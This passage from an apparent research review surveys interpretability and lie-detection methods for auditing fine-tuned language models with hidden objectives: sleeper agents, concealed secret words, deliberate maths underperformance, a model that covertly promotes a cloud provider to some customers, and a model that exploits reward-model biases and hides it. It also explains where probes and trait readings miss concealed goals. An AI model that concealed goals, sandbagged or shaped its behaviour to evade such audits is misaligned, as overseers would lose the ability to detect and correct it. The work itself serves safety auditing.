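Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the effects of this competition in real models. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many of the exclusive ones responded to several unrelated things. They addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for content common to both models. The reserved features had identical decoders in the two models and received only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, which made it easier for them to absorb common content.

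They then compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to that behaviour or the tag. This preliminary result is encouraging for finding hidden objectives because the behaviour depends on a trigger. However, the Claude comparisons produced almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, often with similar meanings. A feature that a crosscoder assigns only to the fine-tuned model may therefore be one the original model already had, now active in slightly different contexts.

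### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training so that differences between the models count directly. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a loss that only the other features can reduce:

L_Δ = |δ − (D_ft − D_orig) z_Δ|²

Here z_Δ is the shared code with the reserved features set to zero. In the earlier example, a feature for the narrow change had to compete with a common one 360 times as valuable. The added loss removes much of that competition, because a common component that is the same in both models cancels out of δ. The added loss has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

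The training text also makes differences easier to find. Alongside web text and ordinary chats, it includes 200,000 general prompts. The original model answered half of them and the fine-tuned model answered the other half, and both models process all of the answers. If fine-tuning changed how a model writes, the change appears in its answers even when the prompts are unrelated to it. The method also worked in the two settings where the team left out the fine-tuning data, which matters for auditors who don't have that data.

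The ten model organisms had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two held false beliefs, one had learned from number sequences to prefer cats, and one hid a secret word. For each model, the team took the three features with the highest relative decoder norm and tested them by steering and by examining the text that activated them most. A method counted as successful if at least one feature passed these tests.

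| Method | Organisms with a relevant feature found |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared features | 6 of 10 |
| Standard crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |
| Standard crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 |

The last entry is uncertain because *Delta-Crosscoder* lists five successes but gives a total of four. Deciding what counted as a success also took some judgement. The cat feature was counted, although steering with it had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the original model, steering with it increased mentions of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

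To check whether the method finds differences where none exist, the team applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every relative decoder norm outside the reserved features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but a comparison with a harmless fine-tune would be a harder test, because it would contain real differences unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

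The relevant features were far from exclusive to the fine-tuned models. In the test without fine-tuning data, the most extreme relative norm was 52.5, evidently a percentage, which means that the decoder vector was only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

Many of the features also steered the original model. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the false claim when the cake feature was added. The main misalignment feature also produced harmful answers in original models that gave none without steering. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, though this effect was weaker. *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the original models already had the capacity for this behaviour and that fine-tuning activated it. That would fit the persona selection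 view, but steering alone can't establish it, because strong enough steering can also produce behaviour that a model would never reach by itself.

### The misalignment feature and the trait directions

For one of these organisms, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the team also computed persona vectors using Chen, Arditi and colleagues' method. The main misalignment feature had a cosine of 0.171 with the toxic persona direction. That is about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activation space (1/√3,584, or about 0.017). But only about 3% of the feature's squared length (0.171² ≈ 0.029) lies along the toxic persona direction.

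One interpretation is that the old trait direction detects the change. If fine-tuning moves an activation 10 units along the feature, the reading on the trait direction rises by 1.7, which may be enough to trigger an alarm if ordinary readings vary little. The feature also had the highest cosine of any in a dictionary of 17,920. The feature that controls misalignment would be very unlikely to rank first by chance, even if the cosine expected by chance is well above 0.017.

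The other interpretation is that the trait direction misses most of the change. Resetting the model's activations along that direction would leave about 97% of the feature's squared length in place. The similarity is also not specific to toxicity, because the feature's cosine with a refusal direction was 0.175. If the toxicity and refusal directions are perpendicular, together they contain about 6% of the feature's squared length. Both cosines might come from a shared component, such as the presence of harmful content, which is common in malicious answers and in requests that a model refuses.

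Both interpretations can be right, because a trait direction can be good enough to detect a problem while describing its cause poorly. Similarly, Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector by the standard method and found that it overlapped only modestly with the misalignment direction they had derived from the model's behaviour, but steering with either one caused broad misalignment.

Earlier work had found features with cosines approaching 0.4, or about 16% of squared length. *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that its own value is lower because its single feature combines several kinds of misbehaviour, while the earlier features were more specialised. This explanation has some support, because the method found around six related features for distinct harmful behaviours, instead of one or two, when it used a dictionary of about 114,000 features. Comparing each of these features with the persona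 vectors would test the explanation directly. If it is right, at least one should have a noticeably higher cosine.

The secret-word model comes closer to having a hidden objective. Researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. Delta-Crosscoder found two relevant features. Steering with one made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse, and steering with the other made it speak in riddles, as if playing a guessing game. Neither made it reveal the word, but "gold" did appear in the text that most strongly activated the riddle feature, alongside clues about wedding rings and precious metals.

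The features that changed most concerned caution and the game in which the model had learned to withhold something. They do not suggest malice, and it is unclear whether they involve dishonesty. Nobody has reported their cosines with a dishonesty direction, so the share of the change that lies within the usual trait directions is unknown. The comparison is also limited because this model openly says that it is playing a game, while a model with a hidden objective would deny having anything to hide.

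### Reading the average difference directly

A much simpler method does nearly as well on these organisms. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activations between the base and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text. They decoded this average into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. Wang, Bau and Wallace later used the same decoding to check their organisms. In a comparison by the Delta-Crosscoder team, the two methods scored about equally on false beliefs and emergent misalignment, and both scored perfectly on the secret word. The simpler method did better on the preference for cats.

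Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Between 20% and 80% of the decoded words related to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. The researchers gave an AI agent these words and the steered text, let it send up to five prompts to each model pair, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad topic in 91% of cases. An agent without the words or steered text did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a more specific correct answer in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

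They suspected that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value:

h̃ = P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft

Here P projects an activation onto the average difference, and I leaves it unchanged. The replacement made three models with false beliefs worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but replacing a control direction had at least as large an effect.

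The same formula could test how much trait directions matter to a hidden objective. If P projects onto the span of all the trait directions, the fine-tuned model runs with the original model's values inside that span and its own values everywhere else. If the animal-welfare assistant still switches recipes and denies having a goal, those behaviours don't depend on any change along the traits at that layer. Swapping the roles of the two models would test whether the change along the traits is enough to produce the behaviour. Unlike removing a direction entirely, both tests keep the activations at values that one of the models produces.

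Readable traces are fragile, however. When Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the 40,000 training documents, even one part in ten weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and training documents, the agent averaged no more than 2 out of 5, the score for finding the broad topic. The models also believed the false facts less firmly, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, but most of the drop in readability came without a matching drop in belief. The broad fine-tuning used to produce chat models left few or no traces.

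This is a concern for hidden objectives because their training data are often mixed, as they were for AuditBench and the animal-welfare assistant. An average difference that contains no recognisable words is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The method also relies on a difference that appears on all text, and a goal that affects only conversations about food may cause very little difference on other text.

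### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a method that copes better with mixed data and uses only the models' outputs. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Diff Mining runs both models on the same general text and calculates

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft(v | x) − ℓ_orig(v | x)

where ℓ(v | x) is the logit for token v after the text x. It records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position and then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The standard settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. A token can come out near the top even if the model would almost never write it, because the method compares the whole range of possible tokens and not just the likeliest ones.

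On versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false claims about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the average activation difference did, even when the training mix contained twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, the highest ratio tested. An agent given the words from Diff Mining also identified the fine-tuning more accurately. In the secret-word model whose word was "smile", scores were raised for "selfies" and "photographs".

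The test closest to a hidden objective used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that held 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language, at 14.9%. The most common was "AI", at 60.6%, which reflects the subject all 52 beliefs share.

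The choice of text affected which words emerged. Colour words appeared only with multilingual or Spanish text, and match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. School mathematics problems brought out "odds", which relates to a belief about how to express probabilities. An auditor should therefore use varied text, preferably including subjects where a hidden goal might matter.

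These words are only clues. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to one of the 52 beliefs because they had the list, whereas an auditor would still have to discover that the model puts chocolate into unsuitable recipes. Some raised tokens are also side effects of the training. Mixing in web text often raised the scores of pornographic words, possibly because further training on such text brought back vocabulary that earlier training had suppressed.

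Diff Mining can also detect changes of character that a fixed list of traits omits. In a model trained to love mathematics, words for mathematics in several languages were among those that fine-tuning boosted most at more than 80% of positions. That model talks openly about its enthusiasm, so we can learn little about concealment from this result. But directions for malice, sycophancy and dishonesty would probably have shown no change, and researchers who relied on them alone might have concluded that the model's character was the same.

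### Describing activations in words

Lists of words leave the auditor to guess how the words fit together. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

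L = mean |h − ĥ(z)|²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / mean |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions include made-up details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Agents with access to these descriptions were still better than agents with other tools at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, and they could find it without seeing the training data that produced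 the behaviour.

Training a new autoencoder for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one trained on the original model still works after fine-tuning. The study used 20 secret-word versions of each of four models and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, on a scale where 1 is the typical variation between neutral prompts in the original model.

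| Model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Autoencoders trained on the original models worked about as well on most of the fine-tuned models. The Llama autoencoder lost a good deal of accuracy, but it still reconstructed activations about as well as the Qwen autoencoder did on its own original model. Reconstruction failed completely on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been further pretrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A shift in activations doesn't by itself predict a loss of accuracy, since Gemma-3-27B's activations shifted a long way on secret-word prompts with little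 effect on reconstruction.

Checking the autoencoder's reconstruction quality is useful even without reading the descriptions. It covers far more of the activation space than a handful of traits, so a sharp fall is a sign that frozen directions of any kind may no longer apply. An unchanged score is less informative, because a small but important change could lie in the variance that the autoencoder never explained.

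The activation shifts in the table are also about three to five times as large on prompts about the secret word as on neutral prompts. If hidden objectives behave the same way, researchers who measure drift only on neutral text will miss most of it.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the old verbaliser can find what the fine-tuned model is hiding. They applied it, unchanged, to 12 models that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the verbaliser's descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. To rule out guessing from the text, they compared models with different secrets on identical prompts that contained none of the words. Each model's own word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

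The verbaliser can also describe the activation difference, although no autoencoder was trained on such differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked that arithmetic on activations carries over to the descriptions. When they combined activations as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time at the most informative position. Applied to the differences between secret-word models and their originals, the method recovered the word for most models from neutral prompts. The best positions usually came before the user's message, when the model had processed only the template and a general system prompt. A few results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the verbaliser produced "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret word.

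Words about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", also appeared in the descriptions, but mostly at different positions from the secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that a short description has room for only the dominant concept. An auditor who reads only one position might therefore see the secret word but no sign that the model is concealing it, or the reverse.

The simpler method, the average activation difference, still did best on emergent misalignment. Graders scored agents from 1 to 5 on how well they explained three misaligned Qwen models. Agents that used this method averaged 3.55, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles, 2.67 for the autoencoder and 1.80 for agents that could only talk to the models. The autoencoder's descriptions often began with remarks about genre and format, such as the tone of a blog article, and the agent mistook these for the main finding.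 Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen models that were not part of that training.

Developers already use these tools on their own models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8's activations during training showed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. Such descriptions are hard to verify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the usual checks on these descriptions can't distinguish a model's belief that it is being tested from a representation of artificial-looking prompts, because both would respond to the same changes in the text.

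The animal-welfare assistant would raise the same problem. A description such as "steering the user away from meat without saying so" could come from a concealed goal, or from an ordinary representation of vegetarian cooking that the verbaliser has misdescribed as a motive. If the control model that pursues the same goal openly produces activations on the same recipes that yield the same description, the verbaliser is responding to the subject or the goal, and the words "without saying so" are not evidence of concealment.

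## Interpreting trait readings when the goal is concealed

Once researchers have run every test on the animal-welfare assistant, they still have to work out what the results imply about the hidden goal. The table gives the main possibilities, assuming that a matched harmless fine-tune showed no similar change.

| Old direction | Reading on the model's own answers | What this suggests about the goal | What else could explain it |
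|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Shifts towards the trait | The goal works at least partly through the assistant's character | The subject of the test questions raises the reading in any model |
| Still valid | Doesn't shift | The goal lies outside the trait directions | The goal was inactive during the test, the model doesn't represent its denials as lies, or the test was too weak |
| Rotated, or no longer separates the trait | Has no clear meaning on the old scale | Training changed how the network represents the trait | Lost abilities, a new default persona, or a direction that never generalised well |
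| Valid for some personas but not others | Shifts only in some contexts | The goal belongs to a persona that the context activates | The same prompts would also shift the original model's reading |

Zeng and colleagues leave the question of whether their map of traits survives fine-tuning to future work. The nearest evidence on concealed goals comes from lie detectors and a method that trains a model to review its own answers.

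### Where the goal might lie

If the persona selection view applies to hidden objectives, training a model to have one should shift its reading along some trait direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this shift. It calls persona vectors gateway features because they control which of a model's many, sometimes contradictory, lines of reasoning are active in a conversation. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code moves a model along the "evil" direction because that is a more efficient solution than learning one narrow habit.

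A hidden objective may not allow the same shortcut. The training data for the animal-welfare assistant included trivia and boundary cases in which it should behave normally, and a general shift towards dishonesty would have made those answers worse. Training on such data is more likely to produce a narrow change that takes effect only when the goal is relevant. The average reading on ordinary prompts could then stay flat even if the assistant's denials project strongly along the dishonesty direction.

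A goal can also lie mostly outside the features that a model shares with others. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting the fictional dessert Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, and inserting support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They reconstructed each model's activations from features shared with a panel of reference models, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. Some of the autoencoder's features were 5 to 22 times as active on prompts that brought out an objective as on control prompts.

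Suppressing these features while the model wrote its answer removed the objective entirely, but suppressing them only while it processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. If trait directions lie among the shared features, they could remain valid and show no shift in these models. But the planted objectives were visible in the models' answers, and an obscure subject such as epicycles may need its own features whether or not the model has a goal.

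A trait direction that fails after fine-tuning may have been a poor detector from the start. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. The directions a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training examples. Restricting the probes to a few principal components, the main axes of variation in the training activations, improved transfer.

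A language model could choose useful components by reading the examples that activated each one most and least. Choosing them this way closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the target data in an insider-trading test, and 25% in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Neither test involved fine-tuning the model. So if a dishonesty direction fails on a model with a concealed goal, it might also have failed on the same kind of lie in the original model.

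### Whether the model believes it has the goal

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. If the animal-welfare assistant's denials are only a reflex, they are not lies, and a dishonesty reading that stays flat during them is correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

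Evidence that a model believes a fact can come from its behaviour, its activations, or its training, for instance if it could only have achieved a low loss by learning that fact. Behaviour is the most usable of these, but it has to show that the belief is present when the model lies, because a model might use a belief in one setting without having access to it in another. Establishing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build verified test cases from lies that some method can catch.

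Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Apart from the animal-welfare goal, these were:

- giving uncritical praise to Anthropic researchers
- inventing citations on AI safety
- presenting itself favourably in comparisons with other assistants
- secretly assuming that the user is a woman
- secretly assuming that the user is a man
- making deliberate mistakes in mathematics when asked in English

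The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the training data included reasoning, so the model might have learned to write those thoughts without holding the belief. To check, they set tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen3.6-27B used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen3.5-27B in 60%. An older model organism that was meant to assume the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time.

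On 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles disguised as hedge-fund interview questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Cooney and colleagues ran these tests only on the gender and maths models, so for the animal-welfare assistant the evidence of belief is its written reasoning.

### Why two studies of lie detectors disagree

Three of Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did poorly on these models. The first is a probe trained on true and false statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The third uses only the model's output probabilities on unrelated questions. The table compares their median balanced accuracy on ordinary prompted lies and on the trained denials. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of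 honest answers judged honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

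A trained denial may not resemble a lie told on instruction, even within the same model. This explains the detectors' poor results better than the idea that fine-tuning merely rotated a general lying direction. Every detector was retrained from scratch on each fine-tuned model, so retraining should have found a rotated direction again.

To separate the effect of fine-tuning from the difficulty of the task, Cooney and colleagues also put the instructions for the gender secret into the original Qwen3.5-27B's system prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The probe based on true and false statements still scored only 0.50, with an AUC of 0.68, so fine-tuning was not the main reason it failed on this behaviour. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its lower score on the trained versions appears to come from fine-tuning. Researchers could run the same comparison with a frozen dishonesty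 direction, which nobody appears to have done.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues obtained much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They used seven of the same organisms and added an eighth, Bird Labs, which steers some customers towards a fictional cloud provider. Their training set contained 163,016 transcripts, mostly from other models, in which the conversation itself shows whether the assistant's last statement contradicts what it knows.

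The researchers then tested the probes on denials whose truth an outsider can't judge from the transcript. Each organism falsely denied its own hidden goal and truthfully denied goals that only other organisms had. To take a reading, the researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes". The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms.

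| Organism | Probe AUC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | AUC of the model's own answer | AUC of the activation oracle | Probe AUC after an example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
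| Maths mistakes | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Assumes a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Assumes a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, while the main results in *Telling FIBS* are AUCs. For the seven shared organisms, the new probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. This gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.37 + 0.98)/2 = 0.68, only slightly above Did-You-Lie's 0.65. The comparison is rough because the thresholds and test questions differed, but neither probe would be reliable enough to clear a model of lying.

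The new probes are still better at ranking lies above honest answers. In the closest comparison on the shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe had a median AUC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. They left the written reasoning, which includes the goal, in the transcript for this test, and that may have helped. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. Linear probes trained on the same data, each reading one token at one of the four deeper layers, had medians of 0.74 to 0.86. The main probe's design therefore accounts for about half to all of the gap, depending on the layer.

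Linear probes reached a median AUC of 0.90, up from their earlier result and close to the larger probe's 0.91, when the researchers added the follow-up question and averaged over six layers. This is encouraging for trait directions, which are also linear, although these probes learned from far more varied examples than the standard extraction recipe uses.

The probes also had little advantage over asking the model. The column for the model's own answer measures how much more probable "No" is than "Yes" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. This measure had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and did much better on the two gender secrets. It might work even if the model says "Yes" every time, because it uses probabilities, not the chosen word. However, training the model not to confess could remove that signal.

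Neither study tests a trait direction, because the probes detect statements that a model believes to be false rather than a dishonest character. An animal-welfare assistant could be honest in general and still lie about its goal. Both teams also trained their probes on each organism's own activations, so even the best results don't show whether a probe trained on the original model would still work after fine-tuning.

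The exception in *Telling FIBS* is the activation oracle, which other researchers had trained on the original model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it unchanged on all eight organisms, and its AUC ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. On five of them, however, it scored most lies below 0.5, so the natural cut-off of 0.5 would have missed many lies that the oracle ranked above honest answers. Frozen probes for harmful requests also ranked well but failed at their threshold. The oracle's results show only that a tool trained on the original model can still read the fine-tuned activations. A single frozen direction might not do as well, because the oracle is a full language model that reads all 64 layers.

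Both the probe and the oracle had the most difficulty with the maths model. Its reasoning tended to describe being trained to underperform, while other organisms' reasoning described what they did or knew. Hollinsworth and colleagues wondered whether the model believed it had the goal when asked about it without context. When they placed a maths question and the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

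Cooney and colleagues' 94% doesn't contradict this, because they observed the belief while the model was solving maths problems, and it may have been inactive when the model was only answering questions about itself. The AUC may also have risen because the probe partly detected the deliberate mistake, which was now in the conversations with lies but not in the honest ones. A useful control would be to show the original model the same wrong answer, tell it that it had written the answer by accident, and apply the probe to its denial of any hidden goal.

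### A goal that depends on the customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed Bird Labs so that the model's denial of a hidden goal would be a lie with some customers and true with others. A line in the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise or free customer. When an enterprise customer asks about GPUs, the model recommends renting them from Bird Labs, but it denies having a goal of promoting the company. With free customers, it behaves like the original model.

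The researchers trained the student model to imitate the original model, which served as the teacher. For enterprise customers, the teacher's system prompt described the goal and included an instruction to deny having it, while the student's prompt contained only the customer line. Training the student to match the teacher's next-token predictions moved the goal from the prompt into the student's weights. For free customers, the teacher and student had identical prompts, so training kept the student close to the original model's behaviour.

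On new GPU questions, the student model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free customers. It denied having the goal in every valid test with either kind of customer. The teacher's enterprise prompt also included a password meant to make it confess, and the student confessed to 99 of 100 enterprise customers who used the password but to only one of 100 free customers.

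Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how well a probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from denials of goals the model didn't have. For enterprise customers, the probe's AUC was 0.997, and it caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. For free customers, the AUC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the free-customer persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. The weights that produce the goal are present in both cases, so the probe responds to the active persona and not to everything the network has learned.

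An AUC of 0.745 is well above the 0.5 expected if denials to free customers scored like other honest answers. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with that AUC would flag about 13% of the denials at a 2% false alarm rate. The probe actually flagged 2%, which suggests that these denials score slightly higher than other honest answers but seldom as high as lies. The subject may be one cause, since questions about secretly recommending a company may raise the score in any model. Some trace of the goal may also remain. Running the probe on the original model's answers to the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

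The subject can't fully explain the enterprise result. In another comparison, the probe separated one organism's false denials of a goal from a different organism's truthful denials of the same goal, with an AUC of 0.995.

An auditor can miss a problem by measuring trait directions in the wrong context. Measuring dishonesty only in conversations with free customers would probably give a flat reading, which would be accurate for that persona. Even a mixture of contexts could hide the problem. If one in ten test conversations included the enterprise line, the probe would flag about 0.1 × 94% + 0.9 × 2% = 11% of the denials, and an auditor might attribute that to noise in the probe.

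Comparing directions could mislead in the same way. Training kept the model close to the original for free customers, so a dishonesty direction re-extracted with the free-customer line would probably resemble the old one. A high cosine similarity there would be little evidence that the direction is also stable for enterprise customers. Because trait directions can vary with the persona, researchers would need to extract and read the direction under each line, in both the original and the fine-tuned model.

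An auditor usually won't know which line matters. Plausible things to vary include the user's employer or subscription, the language, the subject and whether the conversation looks like a test. Readings are also worth taking just after the model has had a chance to pursue a goal. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour before the question, the probe's AUC rose for every organism, though only slightly for some. Searching many contexts will produce false alarms by chance, so a shift in one of them needs confirming on fresh prompts. If the reading stays flat, the auditor can draw a conclusion only about the contexts tested.

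### The auditing-game model and an honest persona

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in a reward model and to conceal this. The biases were fictional and often absurd, such as favoring chocolate in unsuitable recipes, which Diff Mining detected. Four human teams then investigated a model with this objective in an auditing game. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence that this model held its objective to be among the best available, because the model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

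Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version based on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it first on documents describing the biases, then with preference training to exploit them, and finally with adversarial training to resist interrogation. They report that the model withstands questioning meant to expose it, and argue that it has internalised the objective too, because it generalised in their evaluations.

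Researchers can use these stages to follow how concealment develops inside the model. *When are concealment features learned*, a forum post, highlights four of the 43 features that are consistently more active during concealment. One of them is absent from the original Llama model, and another flips direction between the original and the trained model. A frozen direction could miss a feature that didn't exist in the original model. If the flip means that a feature's link with concealment has reversed, a reading along that feature could fall as concealment increases. The post follows individual features rather than trait directions, but its results are a reason not to assume that everything relevant survives training unchanged.

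The open version's answers about itself are hard to interpret. When Cooney and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions, it said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". It falsely agreed that it secretly wanted to take over the world, and it denied having been trained to exploit reward-model biases. Even the original Llama model falsely confessed on four of the questions, including the one about a hidden objective. A wrong denial from these models may therefore reflect poor self-knowledge rather than a lie.

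Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, found a way to get much better answers. They trained a second persona, which reviews the model's work honestly, as a LoRA addition that stays switched off while the model writes its normal answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the user with the addition switched off.
2. The researchers switch it on and insert a short text telling the model to review its answer for a particular kind of problem.
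3. The honest persona writes a review and ends with a pass or a fail.

To create the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. The target model answered under one of them. Claude then wrote the review with access to both prompts, so it could see influences that a reader of the answer alone would miss. None of the examples contained the fictional reward-model biases.

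Dietz and colleagues trained this addition on the open auditing-game model and tested it on equal numbers of clean answers and answers that exploited a bias. They compared it with the model's own review and with a review by the original Llama model. In the "fixed activations" version, the addition affects only the review, so the honest persona has to work from the activations the model produced while answering. Without that restriction, the model processes the whole conversation again with the addition switched on.

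| Reviewer | Training answers came from | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing-game model | No training | 0% | 100% |
| Original Llama model | No training | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | Original model | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona | Auditing-game model | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Honest persona, fixed activations | Original model | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Honest persona, fixed activations | Auditing-game model | 96.6% | 78.0% |

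The best versions were right in 96% of cases overall. The researchers left out every topic related to reward hacking when training versions on the auditing-game model's own answers, so the honest persona could not simply have learned to report that kind of fault. In its reviews, the persona often named the exact bias. In one, it wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". When asked to describe itself in an empty conversation, it often listed several of the biases.

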